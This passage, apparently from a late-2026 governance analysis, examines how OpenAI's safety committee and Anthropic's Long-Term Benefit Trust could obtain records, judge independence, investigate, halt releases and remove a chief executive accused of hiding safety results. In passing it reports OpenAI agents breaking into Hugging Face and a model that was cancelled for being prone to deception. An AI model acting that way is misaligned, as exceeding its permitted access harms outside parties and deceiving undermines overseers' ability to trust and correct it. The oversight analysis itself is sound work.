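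The trust has another right that could be far more useful. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an agreement between the trustees and Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Neither would usually justify withholding a safety evaluation. By this description, the trustees' collective right is broader than the one California secured for Kolter, who can count only on what OpenAI Group's board receives.

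The weakness of a right to request information is that the company officers who answer requests work for the chief executive. They could reply slowly, or describe an evaluation as unfinished. A trustee may also never ask about a test they don't know exists. An employee's report can help even if it proves nothing, because it can include the test's name, its date and who ran it. The trustee can then request a specific file, which is harder for the company to deflect than a request for everything about safety.

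### Whether Class T directors can share what they learn

Class T directors have the same full inspection right as any other Anthropic director, so the simplest way for the trustees to get information might be to ask one of them. But the director may not be free to answer. Directors owe duties to the company, including a duty to protect its confidential information, even when a single stockholder elected them.

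Delaware's courts nevertheless allow directors to share some board information with stockholders. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that a stockholder that has placed a director on the board is generally entitled to the same information as that director, if everyone understands that the director acts as its representative. But in *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024), a director of the biotechnology company Illumina had passed privileged material to the investor Carl Icahn's firm, which used it in a lawsuit, and the court struck the material from the complaint. Icahn had nominated the director but needed other stockholders' votes to elect him.

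The trust has a better claim to information than Icahn, since it elects the Class T directors with its own vote and can remove them. But in the usual case an investment firm puts one of its own partners on a board, whereas Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are not trustees. Anthropic could argue that they are independent directors whom the trust merely selects. The trust's purpose of keeping the company to its mission supports the trust's claim, because trustees can hardly judge the directors without knowing what the directors knew.

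A Class T director could probably tell the trustees about a serious accusation if the trustees kept it confidential and sharing it served the company. Sharing the lawyers' advice would be riskier, because a court might decide that the company had waived its right to keep that advice from opponents in court. An earlier agreement or a board confidentiality policy could also restrict what directors pass on. Anthropic's listing is another reason for care, because news of a hidden safety problem could move the share price. US disclosure rules allow a company to share such news with people who have expressly agreed to keep it confidential.

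Permission to share information also doesn't oblige a director to share it. These cases mostly concern what a company may withhold or what a stockholder may use, so they would not help the trustees much if a director preferred to keep quiet. The trustees could then ask Anthropic for the information themselves or replace the director.

### If the chief executive withheld a test result

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the chief executive has the finding removed from the directors' briefing. The evaluator reports this to a member of OpenAI's committee or to one of Anthropic's trustees. The test results, the drafts of the briefing, and the messages about the change would largely settle whether the report is true. The table shows who could get these records without the chief executive's agreement.

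| Who asks | Records they could obtain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman | OpenAI Group's test results, briefing drafts and internal messages | May need a court order if officers refuse |
| Kolter | The final briefing and other papers that OpenAI Group's board received | These show that the result is missing, not what it was |
| Christiano | The Foundation's own records, and whatever the observer seat allows | No guarantee from either state |
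| The OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI Group's research and access to its staff | Needs a majority; the accused is a member |
| Anthropic's trustees, under their agreement | Test results and probably briefing drafts, plus the Risk Report and feedback on it | The chief executive's subordinates answer the request |
| Anthropic's trust, as a stockholder | Board minutes and materials that directors received for their decisions | Unlikely to include the withheld result |
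| A Class T director | Anthropic's test results, briefing drafts and internal messages | May need a court order; limits on sharing with the trustees |

An evaluator at either company would therefore do best to reach a director of the company that holds the records. An evaluator at OpenAI can do this by choosing the right member of the safety committee. An evaluator at Anthropic who writes to a trustee depends on the trustee either involving a Class T director early or getting a full answer from the company.

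A director who wins in court may still wait weeks for the records, and the model could be released in that time. Much therefore depends on whether the general counsel or the head of the evaluation team hands over the files when a director first asks. A clear legal right makes this easier for them, because they can tell the chief executive they had no choice.

The accused has inspection rights as well. Altman and Dario Amodei are both directors, so either could ask to see the evaluator's report and the advice of the company's lawyers. The company could object that the request had an improper purpose, such as identifying and punishing the evaluator. The other directors could also use the exception in *Kalisman* to form a committee that excludes the chief executive and has its own lawyers. But they have to do so openly, which tells the accused that an inquiry has begun, so the directors have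 good reason to secure the test results and messages first.

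## Whether the members are independent of the people accused

No current member of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust works for the chief executive of the company they oversee, so an employee could accuse Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to any of them without reporting to a subordinate of the accused. That was not true of OpenAI's committee in the summer of 2024, and other ties remain at both companies. Altman sits on the board that chooses the committee's members, and in August 2026 one of Anthropic's trustees left to work for Amodei's sister.

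Independence depends on who chooses the members, who can end their service, who pays them, what ties they have to the accused, and who has to stand aside. These answers can differ depending on who is accused, which formal definitions of independence mostly leave out.

### Independence from the company and from a particular person

The Nasdaq exchange tests whether a listed company's directors are independent of the company. A director fails the test if they have worked there in the past three years, have a close relative who is an executive there, or have received more than $120,000 from it in a year, apart from board fees. The board must also be satisfied that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. Owning the company's stock does not disqualify anyone. The test applies to Anthropic's directors, but not to the trustees, who are not directors, or to OpenAI, which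 has no listed shares.

A director can pass a test like this and still owe a great deal to the accused. The decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, depended partly on whether W. J. Rankin, a retired executive on the board, was independent of the chief executive. Rankin had started as an assistant to the chief executive's father and risen to chief financial officer, and the family had helped to get a college building named after him. The lower court considered Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against the chief executive on a question of board structure. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that deciding whether to sue someone is much more serious than differing with them about how to run the board.

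Committee members can lack independence even if they do not depend financially on the accused. In 2003 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on a committee that the software company Oracle had formed to investigate insider-trading claims against its founder, Larry Ellison, and other directors. Both committee members were Stanford professors. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, and others had given the university money or were discussing large gifts to it. The court refused to treat the committee as independent, although neither professor relied on the accused for a living. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), however, the state's Supreme Court held that friendship and shared social circles do not by themselves disqualify a director. The burden of proof explains some of the difference, because a special committee has to prove its independence, whereas the law presumes that ordinary directors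 are independent.

In these stockholders' lawsuits, the courts asked whether one person could bring themselves to act against another. That question applies just as well to an employee's report about a leader.

### When Altman sat on the safety committee

Suppose an employee had written to OpenAI's committee in late June 2024 to say that Altman had hidden a dangerous test result from the directors. Altman was a member and could have expected to see the letter. So could the five senior employees who then served alongside the directors, and all five worked under Altman. They included the heads of preparedness and safety systems, whose teams tested the company's models, so the committee would have included likely witnesses and possibly people involved in hiding the result.

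Altman could have stood aside, though OpenAI's announcement of the committee contained no rule requiring it. Even then, the five employees would have outnumbered the outside directors, who could hardly have discussed the accusation freely in front of them, whether or not the employees had votes. If the committee had found the accusation credible, it could only have made a recommendation to the full board, where Altman also had a seat.

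In OpenAI's defence, it created the committee to review its safety processes, not to judge its leaders, and such a review needs people who know how the processes work. But that June the company also cited the committee in reply to calls for whistleblower protection, which was a poor answer for anyone whose complaint was about Altman.

In September 2024, Altman and the employees left the committee, though Altman remained on the full board. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) gives concern about conflicts of interest as the apparent reason. Four outside directors could now read a letter about Altman, discuss it and decide what to do without telling anyone who worked for him. The committee also lost most of its inside knowledge, although Kolter, and later Christiano, brought technical expertise from outside the company.

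### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors choose their own successors. They also decide who sits on the safety committee. Altman is a director, but he has only one vote, and no committee member depends on him alone to keep a seat. Still, he has a say in choosing the people who might judge him, and they meet him regularly as a fellow director.

D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit with Altman on the board of OpenAI Group. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". An accusation against Altman would test whether potential profits influence these directors, since dismissing a well-known chief executive could cost investors billions. Aprill nevertheless considered the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals,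 which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

The states tried to deal with the commercial pressure by changing what directors may consider. Delaware's conditions for the restructuring require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. That would help if someone reported that Altman had concealed a dangerous capability, but it would help less if the report was that he had punished a researcher and the other directors regarded the case as an employment dispute rather than a safety matter.

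Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, which is another safeguard because he owes no duties to OpenAI Group's investors. Neither does Christiano. However, the Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, so the charity they serve would also lose money if a scandal reduced the company's value. Kolter and Christiano also observe OpenAI Group's board meetings, so their position makes them more independent of the company's commercial interests than of Altman.

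Some members also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service, Poe, has sold access to OpenAI's models. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security start-up that tests AI developers' models and worked with OpenAI on testing o3-mini before its release in January 2025. An employee might reasonably wonder whether either business would suffer if its relationship with Altman worsened. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Quora already had its tie to OpenAI. His vote is far better evidence of independence than Rankin's at Blue Bell, because D'Angelo was voting on whether the chief executive should keep his job.

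Christiano left OpenAI's staff in 2021, so he would pass Nasdaq's three-year test if it applied. When he joined the board, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the company's leadership took the issue. Someone willing to make that criticism in public is probably willing to hear bad news about the company. It is harder to know how he would respond to bad news about Altman. Altman might also object to being judged by a former trustee of Anthropic, a competitor, although the trustees had no financial stake in it.

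Tax-exempt nonprofits like the Foundation must list each director's pay in an annual public tax return. These returns appear long after the year they cover, and OpenAI Group does not file one because it is a commercial company. The amount of pay matters less than whether Altman could reduce it. A director's fee set by the whole board gives him little power over any one member, but a consulting contract with his management team would give him a great deal.

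### How Anthropic's trustees are chosen and paid

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Both seem right. Founders who want a real check on themselves will look for people who care about the mission, but are likely to find them among people they already know and trust. Christiano, for instance, had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders.

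The founders' influence over the membership has since become less direct, because trustees elect their own successors. They must consult the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he cannot formally block a candidate. He can still object in private before each election, and trustees who want to work well with the company may prefer a candidate it likes. Daniela Amodei welcomed Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs in the announcements of their appointments, which suggests that the company was happy with all three.

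Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body. The one-year terms support that description in one respect, since a trustee who wants another year needs the votes of the other trustees, not of anyone accused. But annual elections also make it easy to drop a colleague without giving a reason. If most trustees want a quiet relationship with the company, one who keeps asking about an employee's letter could fail to win another term. Frequent turnover also leaves trustees less time to learn how the company works and become known to its staff. As of early December 2026, Bernanke has served for about five months and Stubbs for less than two, so they have had little time to do either, or to grow close to the Amodeis.

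The bar on financial interests is the trust's clearest strength. Most people with power over Anthropic would gain from a high share price, but Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity.

Even with a ban on equity, trustees could receive fees for their service, and a fee that management set and could withdraw would weaken their independence. Gifts to a trustee's employer would be harder to spot. In October 2026, as Kahn reported, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that would donate to philanthropic organizations. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL said was expected before the listing, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Shah runs a global health charity and Fontaine a think tank, and organizations like these depend on donations. The fund is separate from the trust, and the possible conflict is hypothetical, but it would make sense to hold trustees to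 Nasdaq's standard for directors. Nasdaq would not consider a director independent if the director ran a charity to which the company gave more than $200,000 or 5% of the charity's revenue, whichever was greater.

Two trustees also have looser ties. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that Stubbs had helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Claude. His departure as the faculty's senior adviser on AI became public less than three weeks before his appointment to the trust, and he still serves on the faculty's generative AI committee. This looks less worrying than the Stanford ties in the Oracle case, where the accused were giving money to the university, because Harvard is Anthropic's customer.

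Shah's tie is more personal but more distant. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, Shah used to be managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. He had already left GiveWell to run a grant-making organization when Shah arrived. Under *Beam*, a connection like this would fall far short of disqualifying a director. But an employee deciding whether to accuse a member of the Amodei family might want to know about it.

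### The trustee who became an executive

When Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said he planned to return to Stanford University in July to lead a research center and a scholarship program. On 4 August Anthropic instead named him its first chief global affairs officer. Dastin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar would manage the company's relations with governments and report to Daniela Amodei.

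Cuéllar left the trust to take the job, so he was presumably still a trustee while he discussed it. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours then. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. If a letter accused one of them, the trustee might, without being consciously dishonest, put off reading it closely or ask management for its side before protecting the evidence. The prospect of such a job also largely defeats the purpose of the bar on equity, because executives usually receive stock, and a trustee who expects to become an executive can expect to own some.

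The move also shows every other trustee that a job like this is possible. An employee who had written to Cuéllar in confidence in the spring would have found him working for Anthropic's president by the end of the summer, and he would still have known what the letter said. There is no sign that any employee did so, but anyone considering confiding in a trustee now has to allow for the possibility that the trustee will take a similar job.

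Anthropic has a reasonable case for hiring Cuéllar. A spokesperson told Dastin that the company wanted a consensus builder with experience of both government and AI. Cuéllar had co-led a study that informed SB 53, California's law protecting AI whistleblowers, so he does not seem hostile to internal dissent. He gave up his seat on the trust rather than try to hold both positions. A permanent ban on hiring former trustees might also deter the experienced people the trust needs.

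A narrower rule would deal with most of the problem. US law bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organization with which they are negotiating a job. A similar rule for trustees, and a waiting period of a year or two before they could join the company, would make a future job there much less tempting. Jason Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran. A job offer from Anthropic is a more serious conflict than one involving an outside employer, because Anthropic is the company the trustees oversee.

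### Daniela Amodei's position on the board

Anthropic's registration statement lists Daniela Amodei as both president and chair of the board. A chair usually sets the agenda and runs the meetings. An accusation against Dario Amodei could therefore reach a board chaired by his sister, who is also his fellow founder and a senior member of his management team. In *Harbor Finance Partners v. Huizenga* (1999), the Delaware Court of Chancery doubted that a director could impartially judge a claim against his brother-in-law, and a sister is a closer relative.

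She also sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control the choice of board candidates, which would exclude an executive from such a committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", one in which a single person, group or organization holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. KSL reported that the trust holds this majority at Anthropic, so the voting power of a body meant to check management allows an executive to sit on the committee.

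The trust chooses four directors, one of whom has a special "designated" status. 凤凰网 reported that when the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. If the trustees wanted to replace the designated director for ignoring an accusation against Dario Amodei, his sister, who sits on the committee, would help decide whether to challenge the decision unless she stood aside.

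Anthropic argues that its founders care about its mission and understand it better than anyone. In the registration statement, as KSL reported, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument has some merit, since outside directors answerable only to investors might have less interest in a report about safety. Separating the posts of chair and chief executive is also better than combining them. But commitment to the mission does not make someone independent enough to judge a report about their own brother.

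The board has ways to act without her. Hastings is the lead independent director, a post that companies create partly so that someone else can lead the board when the chair has a conflict. Even a controlled company must hold regular meetings of its independent directors without management, so Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan can use those meetings to discuss an accusation without either of the Amodeis present. For a report about Dario Amodei, Hastings is therefore as promising a recipient as the two members of the safety and risk committee.

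### When the accused has to stand aside

Delaware law has no general rule that an accused director must leave the room or abstain from voting, and mainly uses the threat of a lawsuit to deter self-interested votes. Judges normally defer to a board's business decisions, but they look much harder at decisions in which directors had a personal stake, and a director who votes to protect himself may breach the duty of loyalty. Boards therefore usually ask a conflicted director to stand aside or give the matter to a committee without that director. Someone still has to raise the conflict, which is awkward when the conflicted person runs the company.

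Before Anthropic listed its shares, its charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. A vote on his own conduct would be the clearest conflict. But the rule did not stop him from casting his ordinary vote as a director, and it did not apply to relatives. Anthropic may have changed the rule when it amended its charter for the listing.

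OpenAI's position is less clear. For years it said in its tax filings that the public could see its conflict-of-interest rules, but Wired reported in January 2024 that the company had stopped providing them. That March OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the policy, but it did not say when an accused director would have to stand aside. Such policies mostly deal with financial interests, such as a director's stake in a supplier. Altman should not take part in a discussion of whether he deceived the board, even if he has no financial conflict.

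Anthropic's trustees would not normally be the people accused, so the main issue is whether they are loyal to someone who is accused. Trust law requires trustees to put the trust's purpose ahead of their own interests, which should bar them from judging a prospective employer. But Delaware law allows a trust agreement to relax this duty, so the protection depends on the wording of the agreement Anthropic filed with its registration statement.

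## How they can investigate and restrain an accused leader

OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if Sam Altman objects. But it has no published power to hire lawyers or investigate a person, and it is unclear whether it could stop a leader from misusing a model inside the company. Anthropic's trust has no authority over management, so it has to persuade the directors or replace them. The directors could order a full inquiry and cut off a leader's access to models if enough of them agree.

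### What an inquiry needs

Someone with clear authority has to open an inquiry into a chief executive, because staff who are unsure whether they may talk to an investigator will usually ask their managers. The inquiry needs money, and lawyers who do not answer to the accused. A company's general counsel normally reports to the chief executive, and an outside firm that does regular work for management may not want to lose a client. The investigators also need to interview staff and have access to the systems that record who ran a test or used a model.

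Committees and trusts must stop people from deleting records, even by accident. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their activity crashed an internal service. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it wiped the message board the agents had been using, according to Not For Private Gain. An executive could deliberately destroy records in a similar way and claim it was maintenance.

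Witnesses need to know that the accused leader cannot fire them during the inquiry. They should also know whom the investigating lawyers represent, normally the company or the committee that hired them, because that client can later decide to disclose what a witness told the lawyers.

The audit committee of a listed company is a useful comparison for these powers. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the committee hire the independent lawyers and other advisers it considers necessary for its duties. The company must pay them what the committee considers appropriate, so a chief executive cannot end an inquiry by refusing to fund it. But the committee cannot force former employees to talk, and its duties mostly concern accounting.

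| What an inquiry needs | A listed company's audit committee | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to open it | Yes, for accounting complaints | Can review safety processes; no published power to investigate a person | No authority over management; can ask the board to open one |
| A budget | Yes, by law | Unpublished | Can request resources; Anthropic may refuse a disproportionate expense |
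| Its own lawyers | Yes, by law | Unpublished | Would probably need Anthropic to pay |
| Access to staff and systems | Through directors' inspection rights and the committee's charter | Meetings with safety teams; the Foundation can request OpenAI Group's staff | Can request information |
| Preservation of records | No specific power in section 301 | No published power | Can ask the company or the board |
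| Protection for witnesses | Anonymous complaints, and a separate law against retaliation | Depends on company policy and general whistleblower law | Depends on company policy and general whistleblower law |

Anthropic's audit committee has had the statutory powers since the company listed its shares. OpenAI has no listed shares, so none of its committees has these powers by law. The memorandum with California requires OpenAI Group to have an audit and risk committee of only independent directors, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

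### The safety committee's money and staff

The closest thing to a charter for OpenAI's safety committee is a written resolution that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024. Its full text was still unpublished in September 2026, but the memorandum quotes a passage on overseeing and reviewing safety and security processes. An accusation that Altman hid a test result would fall within that passage because it concerns how the company tests its models. But investigating one person's conduct is different from reviewing a process, and outsiders cannot tell whether the resolution lets the committee hire a law firm for such an investigation.

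The OpenAI Foundation could afford an investigation. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. But if the committee has to ask the Foundation's full board to approve the expense, Altman, as a director, would normally learn of the request.

The committee also seems short of staff. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and the other members of Not For Private Gain had found no sign of dedicated staff, and they wanted OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers. The committee's members do have relevant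 experience. Nicole Seligman was general counsel of Sony and would know how to set up an internal investigation, and Paul Nakasone ran US Cyber Command.

OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. That arrangement works for an accident, because management wants to know what went wrong, but it would be a poor fit if Altman were accused, since his own employees would be gathering the evidence.

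Outside experts could help with the technical side of an investigation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that four organizations, including the evaluator METR, would independently assess the company's models and safeguards, with protocols for talking to employees and settling disputes. Assessors working on site might notice that a test result had disappeared, but their assignment concerns models, so the committee would need other investigators to find out who removed the result and why.

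### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, but that decision can be overruled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities by severity. The company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

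The Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Altman or someone he designates can accept or reject the group's recommendation. The safety committee oversees these decisions and can intervene.

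This version of the framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new one in August 2026, but in November Stokel-Walker still described the same division of roles.

The committee's strongest power comes from clause 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It confirms that the committee can "require mitigation measures" for a model, and can stop its release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The clause does not require the full board's agreement, a point OpenAI's 2024 announcement had left unclear.

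Suppose the Safety Advisory Group advises against a launch, Altman overrules it, and one of its members writes to Zico Kolter. The committee could hold the model even if Altman answered that it had met the company's own thresholds, and would not have to prove that he had lied or broken a rule. If an evaluator plausibly reports a missing result, the committee can hold the model until someone it trusts repeats the test. This power is useful even when the accusation turns out to be wrong, because it delays the company without anyone being fired over an unproven allegation.

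### Whether the committee has delayed a model

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He partly answered that question in May 2026, when he testified in court about two formal requests, but the public still does not know when the committee made them or why.

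Kolter described no pushback from management on the committee's requests, which is good evidence that management takes the committee seriously over releases. But when a chief executive agrees to a request, the committee's power to impose a halt is not tested. There is no public example of the committee overruling Altman.

OpenAI slowed several models later in 2026, but public accounts attribute those decisions to the company. In August it held back its Astra model because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for that reason. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run, then restarted it on 28 August.

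A month later OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) described the cancellation as seemingly unilateral, credited OpenAI for it and did not mention the safety committee. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have been involved. But these cases reveal little about what would happen if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee did not, because in each the leadership publicly supported caution.

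### Accusations that do not involve a release

Halting a release would not stop a leader from secretly using an unreleased model for private ends, so the committee would have to use its wider authority to require mitigation measures. These could include restricting who can use a powerful model or requiring two people to approve each use. Both are ordinary security measures, and the committee's remit covers development as well as deployment. The Preparedness Framework also applies to models used inside the company. Its requirement for safeguards during development has clearly applied to Astra since 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model as Critical for cybersecurity.

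The committee could therefore plausibly tell OpenAI's security staff to suspend Altman's access to a model while it investigated a report. OpenAI might object that clause 11 is about the risks of models, not discipline for officers. The committee seems to have a fairly strong case for limiting Altman's access, but a weak one for ordering his suspension from his job.

Even a limit on access could be hard to enforce, because the security staff work for Altman. If they refused, the Foundation might have to go to court or replace OpenAI Group's directors, while the misuse continued. State law may not help much either. OpenAI uses its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and *Not For Private Gain* points out that this framework largely covers models deployed outside the company. Breaking the Preparedness Framework's rules on internal use would therefore not necessarily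 bring a penalty under SB 53.

The committee has only partial authority to deal with a leader who lies to the board. If Altman had removed a dangerous result from a briefing, the committee could halt any pending release and require evaluators to send their results to it directly. Those steps would correct the flow of information, but the directors of OpenAI Group would decide on any punishment for the lie.

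Retaliation is the hardest case. The committee's right of approval covers OpenAI Group's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. If Altman dismissed the head of an evaluation team just before a launch, the committee could argue that the dismissal needed its approval. The argument would be much weaker for a junior researcher. The committee could delay the launch until someone else had checked the researcher's work, but it has no stated power to reinstate the researcher.

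### What Anthropic's trust and directors can do

The trustees have no halting power like the committee's. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the company's registration statement expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They could urge the board to investigate Dario Amodei, but they could not order him to stop using a model or tell a security engineer to close his account.

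When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it justified the arrangement by the possibility of extreme events. It gave the example of making sure that leaders have incentives to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks. A chief executive who secretly misused a powerful model could well cause an extreme event, so the trustees would have good reason to take up a report of such misuse. They could still act only through advice and their choice of directors.

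The trustees might be able to begin their own inquiry. The agreement that Morley and colleagues described lets the trustees request resources as well as information, and a law firm's fees could count as a resource. But the trust's share in Anthropic carries no economic rights, so it brings in no money to pay the firm. The trustees might have to ask the company to fund an investigation of its own chief executive, and the company could object that the cost was disproportionate to the benefit.

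Anthropic's board has far more power, because Delaware law puts a company's business under its directors' control. The board could form a special committee of Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, the directors elected by the trust, and give the committee full authority over the inquiry. The committee could hire its own lawyers, order staff to preserve their records, suspend Amodei's access to unreleased models, and forbid anyone to fire a witness without its consent.

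These orders depend on board votes. In October, if all six board members had voted, the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three, who included both Amodeis. The trust's directors would have had a majority if Dario Amodei had stood aside or if the trust had filled its empty fourth seat.

Acting quietly would be difficult too. The board of a Delaware company can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. Otherwise it has to meet, and Amodei, as a director, would normally receive notice. An accused leader who sees the notice may have time to delete messages or copy a model before the directors vote.

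An existing committee can meet without the accused leader. The safety and risk committee is the obvious choice, but it can give orders only if the board has delegated that authority. Its power is uncertain even over model releases. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for leaving the decision on a dangerous model to the board.

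The audit committee can hire lawyers without asking the board or the chief executive. Its duties mostly concern accounting, but it could reasonably argue that a concealed safety result might have made the company's financial disclosures misleading. It would have more trouble justifying an investigation into the dismissal of a single researcher. It could establish the facts at the company's expense, but it would normally still need the full board to restrain Amodei.

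## Who has the votes to remove an accused chief executive

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, only the company's own board can dismiss the chief executive. Three members of OpenAI's safety committee sit on OpenAI Group's board, and they would probably need one more vote to dismiss Sam Altman. Without it, the committee's five members appear to have just enough votes at the OpenAI Foundation to replace a director who refused. Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and those four can dismiss Dario Amodei if they all agree. But one of the four seats was empty in October 2026, so a vote on Amodei could have ended in a tie, which would have left him in his job.

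### Dismissing an officer and removing a director

Altman and Amodei are both officers and directors, and losing one position does not mean losing the other. Dismissal as an officer ends a person's job and authority over staff. A Delaware board can dismiss an officer by an ordinary vote, even if the officer's contract has years left, though the company may owe compensation. Anthropic says its board is responsible for selecting and overseeing the chief executive.

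A director who is removed loses their vote, the right to notice of meetings and the right to inspect records. In a Delaware company with stockholders, the other directors normally cannot remove a director, even unanimously, because that power belongs to the stockholders who elect that seat. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation can remove any director. At Anthropic, the trust can remove the Class T directors, and stockholders can remove the other three in a general vote, in which the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

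A dismissed chief executive could therefore still attend the next board meeting. Amodei could keep his seat as long as most of the seven co-founders supported him. If most of them could not agree, their share would vote in the same proportions as the public's shares, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Altman would keep his seat on OpenAI Group's board until the Foundation removed him. The Foundation's bylaws determine how its directors could remove him from the Foundation's own board, and they may require more than a simple majority.

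If a board refuses to dismiss the chief executive, the body that elects the directors can replace those directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the majority stockholder of Westech Capital tried to do so by amending the bylaws to let stockholders remove officers. Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down the new bylaw because running the company, including choosing its officers, is the directors' job.

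### The count at OpenAI

The safety committee has no power over Altman's job, so its members would have to act as directors to remove him. After Larry Summers resigned in November 2025, the Foundation had eight directors: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, Zico Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann (a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation) and Adebayo Ogunlesi (an infrastructure investor). All but Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 brought the Foundation's board to nine and left OpenAI Group's at seven, assuming nobody else has joined or left.

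Dismissing Altman takes four votes on a board of seven. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman together have three, so they would have to persuade Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann or Ogunlesi.

Altman's recusal would not change the number of votes needed to remove him. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it. That means four votes with all seven directors present, and also four if Altman left, because a three-to-three tie would keep him in post. His absence could still make his removal more likely, because a hesitant director may find it easier to vote against someone who is not in the room.

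If no fourth director agreed, the committee's members could turn to the Foundation's board, where they hold five of the nine seats. Five votes are a majority whether or not Altman takes part, so a unanimous committee would need no other director's vote. Before Christiano joined, the committee had four of eight votes and would have needed one more.

This majority is fragile. The committee's five members would need another director's vote if the Foundation's board has grown to ten or eleven, or if one of the five disagreed. The committee might vote three to two to hold back a model, but those three members would need two more votes on the Foundation's board. Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann and Ogunlesi sit on both boards, so if they had just refused to dismiss Altman at OpenAI Group, they would probably oppose replacing a director at the Foundation.

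If the Foundation removed Altman from OpenAI Group's board, six directors would remain, and dismissing him as chief executive would still take four votes. The Foundation would do better to replace one of the directors who had refused with someone who found the evidence convincing. Christiano is an obvious candidate. The Foundation must keep two of its directors off OpenAI Group's board, and he is one of them, but the director he replaced could presumably take his place by staying on the Foundation's board.

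All this could happen within days. The Foundation's directors would have to meet, and Altman would normally receive notice. The Foundation could then replace the OpenAI Group director in writing, without a stockholders' meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. The new board could meet soon afterwards.

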